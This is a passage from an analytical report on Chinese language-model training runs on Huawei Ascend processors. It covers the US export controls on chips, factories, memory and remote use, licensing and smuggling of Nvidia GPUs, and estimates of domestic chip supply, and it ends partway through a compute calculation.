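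*PanGu-Σ* (Ren et al., 2023) describes Huawei's next large model, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.085 trillion parameters. The team trained it on 512 Ascend 910s, a quarter of the number that PanGu-α had started with. They began with PanGu-α's weights and trained on another 329 billion tokens. The part of the model for Chinese beat both the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan on 16 zero-shot tasks.

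Hardware limits also slowed the training of PanGu-Σ. Its weights, gradients and optimiser state needed more memory than the 512 chips had, so the team kept the optimiser state in the host computers' memory and updated only the experts in use. This made training 6.3 times as fast as with an ordinary mixture-of-experts design, and the system processed 69,905 tokens per second. If each token used about 13 billion parameters, utilisation was only about 4%. Processing 329 billion tokens at the reported speed would take 54 days, but the run lasted 100 days. CodeGeeX's training lost a similar share of its time on the same chip.

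Whether the chips and their software kept PanGu-α's training run short depends on its training speed, which its developers never published. At the 12% utilisation that CodeGeeX reached after tuning, 2,048 Ascends could have trained the 207-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 was trained on, in 68 days. The short run would then have been the laboratory's choice, since it gave half the processors to other experiments. At PanGu-Σ's 4%, the same training would have taken about 205 days, and the chips and their software would have been an obstacle.

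Models trained on other processors also had short training runs. Yuan almost certainly ran on Nvidia GPUs and still received less than one token per parameter. Alibaba planned to train PLUG for 120 days and stopped after 35. Among the models whose token counts are known, CodeGeeX had the most tokens per parameter, and it was trained entirely on Ascends. Newer Ascend processors have since been used to train much stronger models, such as *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which performs comparably to the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The weak or missing results of 2021 are better explained by too many parameters for too few tokens than by poor arithmetic on a Chinese chip.

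## How export restrictions reach chips, factories and memory

When the four models came out in 2021, no US limit on chip speed stopped American companies from selling V100s or A100s to China. The United States did restrict sales to particular buyers, but Huawei was the only one of the models' developers among them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has since added rules for chip factories, finished chips, memory and the use of chips after delivery. The stages at which these rules affect a laboratory depend on whether it buys Nvidia's GPUs or Ascends.

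### The buyer

The Entity List names organisations that may receive goods covered by US export rules only with a licence. For most Chinese organisations on the list, the bureau refuses licences by default.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, three months before Huawei launched the Ascend 910. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a 13-count indictment in New York, which accused Huawei of supplying goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without a licence, and of conspiring to obstruct the officials who enforce the sanctions. The notice doesn't mention artificial intelligence. It also adds 68 Huawei affiliates to the list, including HiSilicon, which designed the Ascend 910.

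The Bureau of Industry and Security later added the organisations behind the other models to its Entity List, for military reasons. *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added Inspur's parent company. *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added Peng Cheng Laboratory, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) added Zhipu ten days later, and *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added BAAI.

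| Organisation | Connection with the models | In force from | Stated reason | Entry extended to foreign-made goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur Group | Yuan 1.0 | 2 March 2023 | Acquiring US goods in support of China's military modernisation | Yes |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 6 January 2025 | The same, with ties to work such as hypersonic weapons | No |
| Zhipu and nine related companies | Lent the A100s for GLM-130B | 16 January 2025 | Advancing military modernisation through AI research | No |
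| BAAI | CPM-2 | 25 March 2025 | Developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence | Yes |
| Six Inspur subsidiaries | Yuan 1.0 | 25 March 2025 | Helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use | Yes |

The bureau's notices contain conclusions but no evidence for them, and some give one reason for listing several organisations. In the passage on hypersonic weapons, the bureau groups Peng Cheng Laboratory with six others, including institutes of optics, without specifying what each did. This is weak evidence that the laboratory itself worked on such weapons. The bureau also gives a single reason for listing BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, so it is unclear which of the two allegedly developed the chips.

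Zhipu played down the effect of its listing, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

A listing can also fail to restrict its intended target because of how it is written. The China newsletter Sinocism points out that the 2023 entry covered Inspur Group but not its subsidiaries, which include the company that makes the servers. American chipmakers could keep supplying the subsidiaries for two more years, within the limits that applied to any Chinese buyer. Baidu does not appear in any of the five notices.

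### The factory

Huawei could still get Ascend 910s after the 2019 listing. At that time, US rules covered American goods, and foreign goods only if controlled American parts made up more than a quarter of their value. Chips that TSMC made in Taiwan normally fell below that share, so TSMC could keep making them for Huawei without the licence that American suppliers needed.

The foreign direct product rule closed this gap by covering goods based on how they were made instead of what they contained. Under the May 2020 version, a foreign factory that used certain American technology, software or equipment needed a licence to make chips designed by Huawei or HiSilicon. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until August 2020, when the bureau extended the rule to any chip made this way if Huawei took part in the transaction. Every leading factory used American equipment, so Huawei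 had no other supplier to turn to when TSMC's deliveries ended that September.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) applied the same idea to all of China. Its rule restricts the manufacture of advanced chips in three ways.

The first requires a Chinese company that has used American design software to get a US licence before sending the design files for a chip above the rule's performance threshold to a factory abroad. The bureau's reason was that chips from Chinese designers had ended up in military use before.

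The second restriction covers tools for making chips in China. Suppliers need a licence to equip a Chinese factory that makes logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, the most advanced working memory, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. The Ascend 910's 7 nm process falls well within the restricted range for logic chips. Licence applications are presumed to be refused, except that those for factories in China owned by American or allied companies are reviewed case by case.

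The third restriction requires American citizens, residents and companies to have a licence to support the production of such chips in China, even if all the equipment is foreign. Earlier rules of this kind applied when someone knew that the work served a weapons programme. The bureau argued that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries made this too hard to know, so the new requirement applies even when nobody can determine the end use.

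A factory abroad can still be deceived about who its chips are for. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered a chip from TSMC that matched one later found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, and the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025). At the same time, the bureau began requiring factories to presume that a chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below exceeds the performance threshold, unless an approved designer or packaging company, or the finished package's transistor count, shows otherwise.

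### The finished chip

The October 2022 rule also set the first general limit on AI chips for China. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

operations per second in trillions × bit length of the numbers ≥ 4,800

data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 GB/s

Multiplying by the bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The exporter has to use the highest score that any format gives, calculated from the theoretical peak speed in the manufacturer's brochure. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in a matrix don't count. Utilisation doesn't affect the score, so a chip whose software wastes most of its speed scores the same as one with the same peak speed that runs well.

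The V100 scores 125 × 16 = 2,000 and the A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A100 is only 4% over the first limit, and its links to other GPUs exactly meet the second, so the bureau seems to have chosen the limits to cover it.

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. By November Nvidia had a replacement, the A800, which was an A100 with its links to other chips cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The A800 could do arithmetic as fast as the A100, and its links were still faster than the V100's. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

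The October 2023 revision dropped the link test and added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The bureau said, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that this was to stop buyers from combining many small chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones. For example, an A100 cut in half would score 2,496, but its density would still be about 6.

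Under the revised rule a chip needs a licence if any of these is true:

- its score is at least 4,800
- its score is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6
- its score is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2

The strictest treatment applies to chips with a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Exporters could at first send chips between the limits to China under a notification procedure. The justification given in the Federal Register (2023) rule is that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

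| Chip | Score | Links to other chips | Over the 2022 limits | Density | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 300 GB/s | No | 2.5 | No |
| Ascend 910 | 4,096 | 90 GB/s | No | 6.6 | Yes |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | 6.0 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | 6.0 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | 19 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | 2.9 | No |

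The table includes Huawei's chip only to show what class of chip it is, because a US export rule doesn't govern a sale from Huawei to a laboratory in Shenzhen in the same way as a sale from Nvidia. Its score of 256 × 16 = 4,096 is twice the V100's and 82% of the A100's. The fastest first-generation version, at 320 TFLOP/s, would score 5,120 and exceed the first limit of 2022. No version would have reached the second limit, 600 GB/s. Even if the 90 GB/s covers only one direction, an Ascend 910 reaches less than half that limit with its network and host connections included.

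The density figure for the Ascend uses the die areas given in Huawei's 2019 slides, 456 mm² for the compute die and 168 mm² for the input and output die. The revised rule put this processor, which Huawei had launched four years earlier, in the most tightly controlled class.

Nvidia built the H20, in the last row, for China after the 2023 revision and kept it just within the limits. Its score is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is just below 3.2.

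### Memory

The H20 was weak at arithmetic, with half the A100's 2023 score, but its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s was more than two and a half times the A100's. Bandwidth matters most when a trained model generates text, because the chip must read all the weights for each new token and does very little arithmetic with each weight. The H20 is therefore faster than the A100 for this work. It needs 6.5 milliseconds to read the 26 GB of weights in a 13-billion-parameter model, while an A100 needs about 17.

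The bureau had begun to control memory separately on 2 December 2024, with a rule on stacks of high-bandwidth memory that again divides performance by area. A stack needs a licence for export to China if it delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The bureau noted that every stack then in production exceeded this limit. The much older stacks on the original Ascend 910 also exceed it. Each of the four delivers 307 GB/s from a little under 100 mm², or more than 3 GB/s per square millimetre.

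American companies make only part of the world's supply, so the rule would have had little effect without its foreign direct product clause, which extends it to the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix because their factories use American equipment. Memory already packaged with a processor is exempt, because the licence requirement then depends on the finished chip's own score. Nvidia could therefore still ship chips below the 2023 limits to China with their memory included, while Huawei could no longer lawfully import the same memory stacks to package with its Ascend processors.

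### Using an Ascend

In May 2025 the controls reached finished Chinese accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warns companies everywhere that using one may break American law. General Prohibition 10, an older provision, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item covered by US export rules while knowing of a violation connected with it, much like a ban on handling stolen goods.

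The argument has two steps. A Chinese-designed chip above the threshold was probably designed with American software or made with equipment derived from American technology, so US rules cover it wherever it was made. Someone then probably needed a licence at one or more of three points:

1. when the designer sent the plans to the factory
2. when the factory sent the chips back
3. when a company subject to the extended Entity List rules, such as Huawei, took part in the transaction

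If nobody obtained the licence, the chip is the product of a violation. The bureau presumes this is true of Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, which it gives as examples rather than a complete list. It advises anyone who wants to use such a chip to ask the supplier for proof of both licences, one for the plans and one for the chips. Those who ignore the warning risk fines, loss of export privileges or prison. The only exemption is for people who obtain a chip to analyse it, for instance by taking it apart.

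The original Ascend 910 isn't on the list, although its score and density put it in the same class. TSMC was allowed at the time to deliver the processors it made in 2019 and 2020, so the machine on which Peng Cheng Laboratory trained PanGu-α should not have involved a violation. That reasoning does not cover any compute dies that TSMC made later for Huawei's shell companies.

A Chinese laboratory with no business abroad has little reason to fear US prosecution. The guidance affects foreign data centres that might buy Ascend chips more, along with Chinese companies that also depend on American suppliers. China's commerce ministry responded within days that anyone who carried out the US measures might be breaking Chinese law, so a company active in both countries could face a penalty whether or not it complied with them.

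### Whether the runs of 2021 were a response to chip controls

It is tempting to read the Chinese models of 2021 as an answer to American chip controls. The order of events doesn't support this.

| Period | Restrictions | Chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei and HiSilicon join the Entity List | Huawei launches the Ascend 910 in August |
| May to September 2020 | The foreign direct product rule ends TSMC's deliveries to Huawei | OpenAI describes GPT-3 in May |
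| April 2021 | Seven Chinese supercomputing organisations join the list | PanGu-α |
| June to December 2021 | No limit on A100s for most buyers | CPM-2, Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan |
| April to July 2022 | No limit on A100s for most buyers | GLM-130B on A100s, CodeGeeX on Ascends |
| August to October 2022 | Licences for the A100, then the general thresholds | |

CPM-2 and Yuan 1.0 were almost certainly trained on Nvidia GPUs, and Titan was trained partly on them. All three appeared at least eight months before the United States restricted the A100. The US government added Inspur to the Entity List 17 months after the company published Yuan, and added BAAI almost four years after CPM-2 appeared.

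Of the four, only PanGu-α gives the claim some support. Huawei had been on the list for two years and without new compute dies for seven months, so it had a strong motive to show that its chip, framework and cloud service could train a model larger than GPT-3. But Huawei had announced the Ascend 910 in October 2018, seven months before its listing, and would have wanted to demonstrate it anyway. American policy may still have influenced Huawei by October 2018, because the United States had warned the whole industry that April by cutting off Huawei's competitor ZTE from American components for several months.

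Peng Cheng Laboratory wasn't forced to use Ascends either. It was free to buy A100s in 2021 and remained so until August 2022. The reasons Zeng and colleagues gave for building the model were about access to GPT-3 and its mostly English training text, not chips.

When the team gave up half of its processors to other projects on the same machine, Huawei could not lawfully have more chips made, so the export controls could have indirectly limited the size of the run.

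The restrictions also covered chip designers other than Huawei. Hygon, whose DCU accelerator the GLM-130B team tried in 2022, had been on the Entity List since June 2019. The seven organisations added to the list in April 2021 include the supercomputing centre in Wuxi and the company behind the Sunway processors. The October 2022 rule cites both rounds of listings and gives military uses of supercomputers as the reason. Like PanGu-α, BaGuaLu therefore ran on hardware whose makers were already subject to restrictions.

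### Licences for the H20 and H200

Since 2025, which Nvidia chips reach China has depended on more than the thresholds. The US government has changed its licensing policy several times without changing the score, and the Chinese government has begun deciding which chips may enter.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed, to China, although the H20 was below the published limits. Nvidia expected this to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and in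 September it told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, this time for a 25% share. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score. It still needs a licence, but under a January 2026 rule the bureau reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and a supplier may ship China no more than half the computing power it ships to American customers.

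The bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, according to a summary of that report by Stanciuc (*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, 2026).

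Very few of these chips arrived in the first half of the year. The committee's records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Although more Chinese buyers were getting licences at the time, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) describes continued scrutiny in both Beijing and Washington.

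In August China let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. It issues its own import licences case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia said in November that it had again stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, and it left Chinese data centres out of its revenue forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If an H200 costs about $30,000, those sales come to about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number licensed by May. The United States had approved the sales, so China's import licensing is the most likely obstacle. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security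 dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

The number of licences is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power China has received. In 2022 a Chinese laboratory needed only money and a supplier to get A100s, but by the end of 2026 it needed approval from two governments to get H200s. Either government could reverse its decision within a few months.

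### Foreign data centres

Chinese companies can still use the chips they own that must stay outside the mainland. A company can send its training text to a data centre in another country, train the model there and bring back only the weights. This does not require a fast connection. At 170 megabits per second, the speed of the link between Baidu and Shenzhen in the *Nebula-I* experiments, sending PanGu-α's 1.1 terabytes of text would take about 14 hours, and bringing back GLM-130B's 260 GB of weights would take less than four.

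Since their 2023 revision, US export rules have required a licence for a company headquartered in China to receive a restricted chip anywhere in the world. But if a Malaysian company lawfully buys the chips and rents computing time on them to a Chinese customer, the rental by itself needs no licence, because the customer receives no chip.

The bureau narrowed this opening a little in a May 2025 policy statement. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the bureau warned that a supplier may need a licence to provide chips to a data centre that trains AI models for companies based in China, if the supplier knows the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese customer remains lawful.

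In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a broader rule that would have required licences for large exports of AI chips to most countries, partly to keep track of who used them. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would go further than the policy statement by letting the Commerce Department require licences for remote use itself.

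### Smuggling

Some chips reach China without any licence. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling investigation. A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the day of the announcement, President Trump decided to allow Nvidia to export H200s to China with a licence.

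In another case, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with sending about 400 A100s to China through Malaysia. That is more than half the number the GLM-130B team used to train its model three years earlier, when such purchases were legal.

These cases depend on someone noticing a false label or an implausible customer, and an exporter usually can't tell where a server is a year after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. A chip could do this by exchanging signals with servers at known places, since the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block large licensed exports of AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.

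## Whether domestic processors can replace restricted ones

Chinese-designed chips can replace restricted ones only if they can train a leading model and China can get enough of them. Huawei's Ascend chips have improved greatly in technical capability since 2022, but supply remains the larger problem.

### Later training runs on Ascend

PanGu-Σ, Huawei's trillion-parameter model of 2023 and the first large Ascend model after CodeGeeX, still ran slowly, using only about 4% of the peak speed of its 512 Ascend 910s. Ren and colleagues estimated that a model of this size would normally need more than 1,000 chips with 32 GB each. Each saved snapshot of the model took up 10 TB, and the servers had to upload their parts in turns because simultaneous uploads saturated the network and made training fail. In zero-shot tests, PanGu-Σ did better than ERNIE 3.0 Titan on 11 of the 16 datasets and worse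 on the other five.

Huawei's researchers also began to use far more text. For *PanGu-π* (2023), they prepared about 1.6 trillion tokens and trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the original Ascend 910. If the larger model was trained on all of the text once, its training used about a quarter more computation than that of PanGu-α, which had 30 times as many parameters.

The big jump came in 2025. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's team describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend processors. By the usual rule, that is

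6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion = 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or 34 times as much as GPT-3 received and about 200 times as much as PanGu-α. The 64 GB of memory on each processor points to the Ascend 910B. At that chip's usual ratings of 320 to 376 TFLOP/s, the run would take 11 to 13 weeks at the reported utilisation.

| Model | Processors | Utilisation before tuning | Utilisation after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
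| CodeGeeX (2022) | 1,536 Ascend 910 | About 6% | About 12% |
| PanGu-Σ (2023) | 512 Ascend 910 | About 0.7% | About 4% |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 8,192 Ascends with 64 GB | 43% | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | About 4,000, later 6,000 | 18.9% | 30.0% |

Huawei's teams published the percentages for 2025. The earlier ones are estimates from training speed.

Pangu Ultra's layout resembles PanGu-α's, with eight tensor slices, eight pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model. Each copy received only 16 of the 2,048 sequences in a batch, so an ordinary pipeline would have been idle for 7/(7 + 16), or 30%, of the time. The team instead gave each processor six short groups of layers from different depths of the model. The first sequence therefore reached the last processor much sooner, and idle time fell to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%. Merging operators and overlapping communication with arithmetic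 raised utilisation from 43% to 52%. This gain of nine percentage points, which the team mislabels a 9% relative gain, makes training about a fifth faster.

The team also reports no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training error that can permanently damage a model. It credits changes to the model, mainly an extra normalisation step after each sublayer, whose initial scale is smaller in models with more layers. In a comparison on a 13-billion-parameter model, only the standard design had spikes. Spikes occur on any make of chip, so this is better evidence for the design than for the hardware. A smooth error curve is also little evidence that the processors kept working, since a run restarted from a saved copy continues where it left off.

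Pangu Ultra's scores put it near the best open models of early 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the pretrained model scored 63.1%, against 64.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 52.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Some of its other results are suspiciously high. On RACE-High, a reading test from Chinese school exams, it scored 97.0%, while none of the three comparison models exceeded 57%. The last phases of training included question banks and a large share of instruction data, which probably taught the model to answer this type of question.

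Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. For *Pangu Ultra MoE*, which has 718 billion parameters, Huawei's team raised the speed from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens per second. Part of this gain came from using 50% more processors, and the rest came from each processor working about 1.6 times as fast. The team simulated about 10,000 model shapes before choosing one. It favoured dimensions divisible by 256 because they split evenly into the 16 × 16 blocks that an Ascend core multiplies.

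All the Pangu models are Huawei's own, so an outside developer's model is a better test of Huawei's Ascend processors. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by engineers at the state-owned phone company China Telecom, reports that the company pretrained a mixture-of-experts model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The model has 285 billion parameters, with 17 billion active for each token. China Telecom also released the weights of a 29-billion-parameter model that it had trained entirely on Ascends with MindSpore.

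Huawei's newer clusters have removed one weakness that shaped PanGu-α by joining hundreds of processors with fast links in a group called a SuperPoD. This let China Telecom shard the weights within each group and do without pipeline stages, which cut the time per step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds in a test on 1,024 processors.

China Telecom's engineers describe the 910C as strong in matrix arithmetic but short of vector speed and memory bandwidth, the same imbalance as in the 2019 design. They chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. Keeping background programs from interfering with training work on the host processors also sped up training by 5 to 10% on 8,192 accelerators, but only 1 to 2% on 512. Small delays slow a large cluster more because all the processors have to wait for the slowest one.

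The published step times don't allow a fair comparison with Pangu Ultra's 52%. In China Telecom's fastest reported test, 1,024 processors handled 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens in 24.5 seconds. The 6 × N × D rule gives a sustained rate of about 17 TFLOP/s per processor, or about 2% of a 910C's peak. But the rule leaves out attention, which accounts for most of the arithmetic at this length. Selecting which earlier tokens to read can alone require nearly three times as much forward-pass arithmetic as the parameters do.

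### What the leading Chinese laboratories used

Developers and journalists often describe a model as "running on Ascend", which can refer to three different jobs. Pretraining teaches the model from trillions of tokens, post-training then adjusts its behaviour with much less computation, and inference is running the finished model.

| Developer | Nvidia chips in pretraining | Work on domestic chips |
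|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, on 2,048 H800s | Inference; post-training of V4 by another team; V5 training planned |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, on H800s | Unclear for Kimi K3 |
| Zhipu | GLM-130B, on A100s | GLM-Image trained on Ascends; GLM-5 adapted to several Chinese chips for inference |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5, on H800s | Vision-language models trained on Baidu's own Kunlun chips |
| Huawei | None for Pangu Ultra and Pangu Ultra MoE | Pretraining on Ascends |
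| China Telecom | None for Xing 4 | Pretraining on Ascends |

DeepSeek is the most informative case because it tried to switch. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower links and weaker software.

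Despite the failure, Ascends could train a large model. Huawei had published one trained on them, Pangu Ultra, four months earlier. Huawei's team could design the model around the chip and write any missing operator itself, whereas DeepSeek had spent years fitting its models and programs to Nvidia's hardware.

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team updated all the parameters, which at 16 bytes each take up 25.6 TB during training, a fifth of the cluster's memory. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also covers full-parameter post-training of the DeepSeek-V4 family on a SuperPoD. This work tests the same operators and communication as pretraining, but for a much shorter time and on far fewer chips.

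DeepSeek seems ready to try training on Huawei's Ascend chips again. Industry sources told the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily that the company plans to train V5 on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek had previously used Ascends mainly for inference. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the newer Ascend 950 as the core hardware. The company's last attempt did not produce a finished training run, and this one may not either.

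Zhipu and Baidu have reported training some models on Chinese processors, but it is unclear which processors pretrained Zhipu's language model GLM-5 or Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascends. It also adapted GLM-5 to run on several Chinese accelerators, but that is evidence only about inference, not training. Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips in April 2025 and later said it had used more than 5,000 of them to train vision-language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

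Smaller research models have also moved to domestic chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes one that understands and generates images and was trained, evaluated and served entirely on Ascends. By late 2026, several Chinese groups could do serious training on domestic chips, but none of the independent laboratories with the strongest language models had shown that it had pretrained one on them.

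### The chips and who makes them

Huawei's later processors are much faster than the Ascend 910, though the newest isn't the fastest by every measure. The scores below use the formula in the US export rules, which multiplies peak speed by bit length.

| Chip | Availability | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | 4,100 |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 5,100 to 6,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 12,000 to 12,800 |
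| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 16,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 to 40,000 |

The scores for the 950 and 960 come from the specifications in Xu's roadmap speech of September 2025. The 950 scores lower than the 910C, but it supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and performs about a quarter more operations per second in that format than the 910C does in 16-bit. It is therefore an improvement mainly for developers who can train in 8-bit.

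Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, which is meant for training, will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Its specifications will match those of Nvidia's H200, which began shipping in 2024.

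Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the compute dies for these chips. It can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC used for the original Ascend 910, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and makes defects more likely. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips were usable, up from about 20% a year earlier. Each 910C needs two working dies, so if the 40% applies to each die, SMIC has to make five dies on average for every 910C.

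Yields remain low for the Ascend 950. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that only a fraction of the chip's compute dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sells the weaker parts in slower versions of the chip, pairing weak memory with weak compute dies, whereas Nvidia sorts only its compute dies this way. Chips sold as the Ascend 950 therefore differ in speed, so a count of chips sold can overstate their total computing power.

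Much of Huawei's output so far has relied on foreign parts. The two million or more TSMC dies from the shell-company orders were enough for about a million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Chinese buyers had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted such sales. At eight stacks per 910C, that would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

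Neither stock can legally grow. SemiAnalysis later expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Huawei has also developed its own memory. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, lists this among the ways the company is trying to narrow the gap with Nvidia. If memory is the scarcest part, a new factory for compute dies will not raise processor output much.

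### How many chips

Estimates of Huawei's production differ by a factor of four for 2025, partly because some count only new 910Cs and others count every Ascend.

| Source of the estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US export control bureau | At most 200,000 AI chips | No figure |
| Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 Ascend 910Cs | About 600,000 Ascend 910Cs; up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total |
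| SemiAnalysis | About 800,000 Ascends of all types | No total |
| Nvidia, for its own Blackwell and Rubin chips | 6 million dies over about four quarters | About 14 million more dies |

All of these figures date from 2025, so those for 2026 are plans or forecasts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the company's figures in October 2025 and counted each die as a GPU. Most of the chips have two dies, so six million dies make about three million chips.

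Computing power is a better comparison than the number of chips. If every Ascend were as fast as a 910C, Huawei's 2025 output would have a combined peak of 0.16 to 0.62 zettaFLOP/s (10²¹ operations per second) with 16-bit numbers. Three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a peak of about 7.5 zettaFLOP/s, so Huawei's total would be 2 to 8% of that. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly put Huawei's total computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025. He expected this to fall to 4% in 2026 because Nvidia would grow faster.

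Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlun unit, add to the domestic supply, but many compete for the same advanced factories and memory. According to Peddie, Huawei conceded in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand.

### What a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

A single training run makes these quantities easier to judge. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on Ascend 910Cs, at 35% utilisation. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, so

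10²⁶ ÷ (7.78 × 10⁶ × 780 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 47,000 chips

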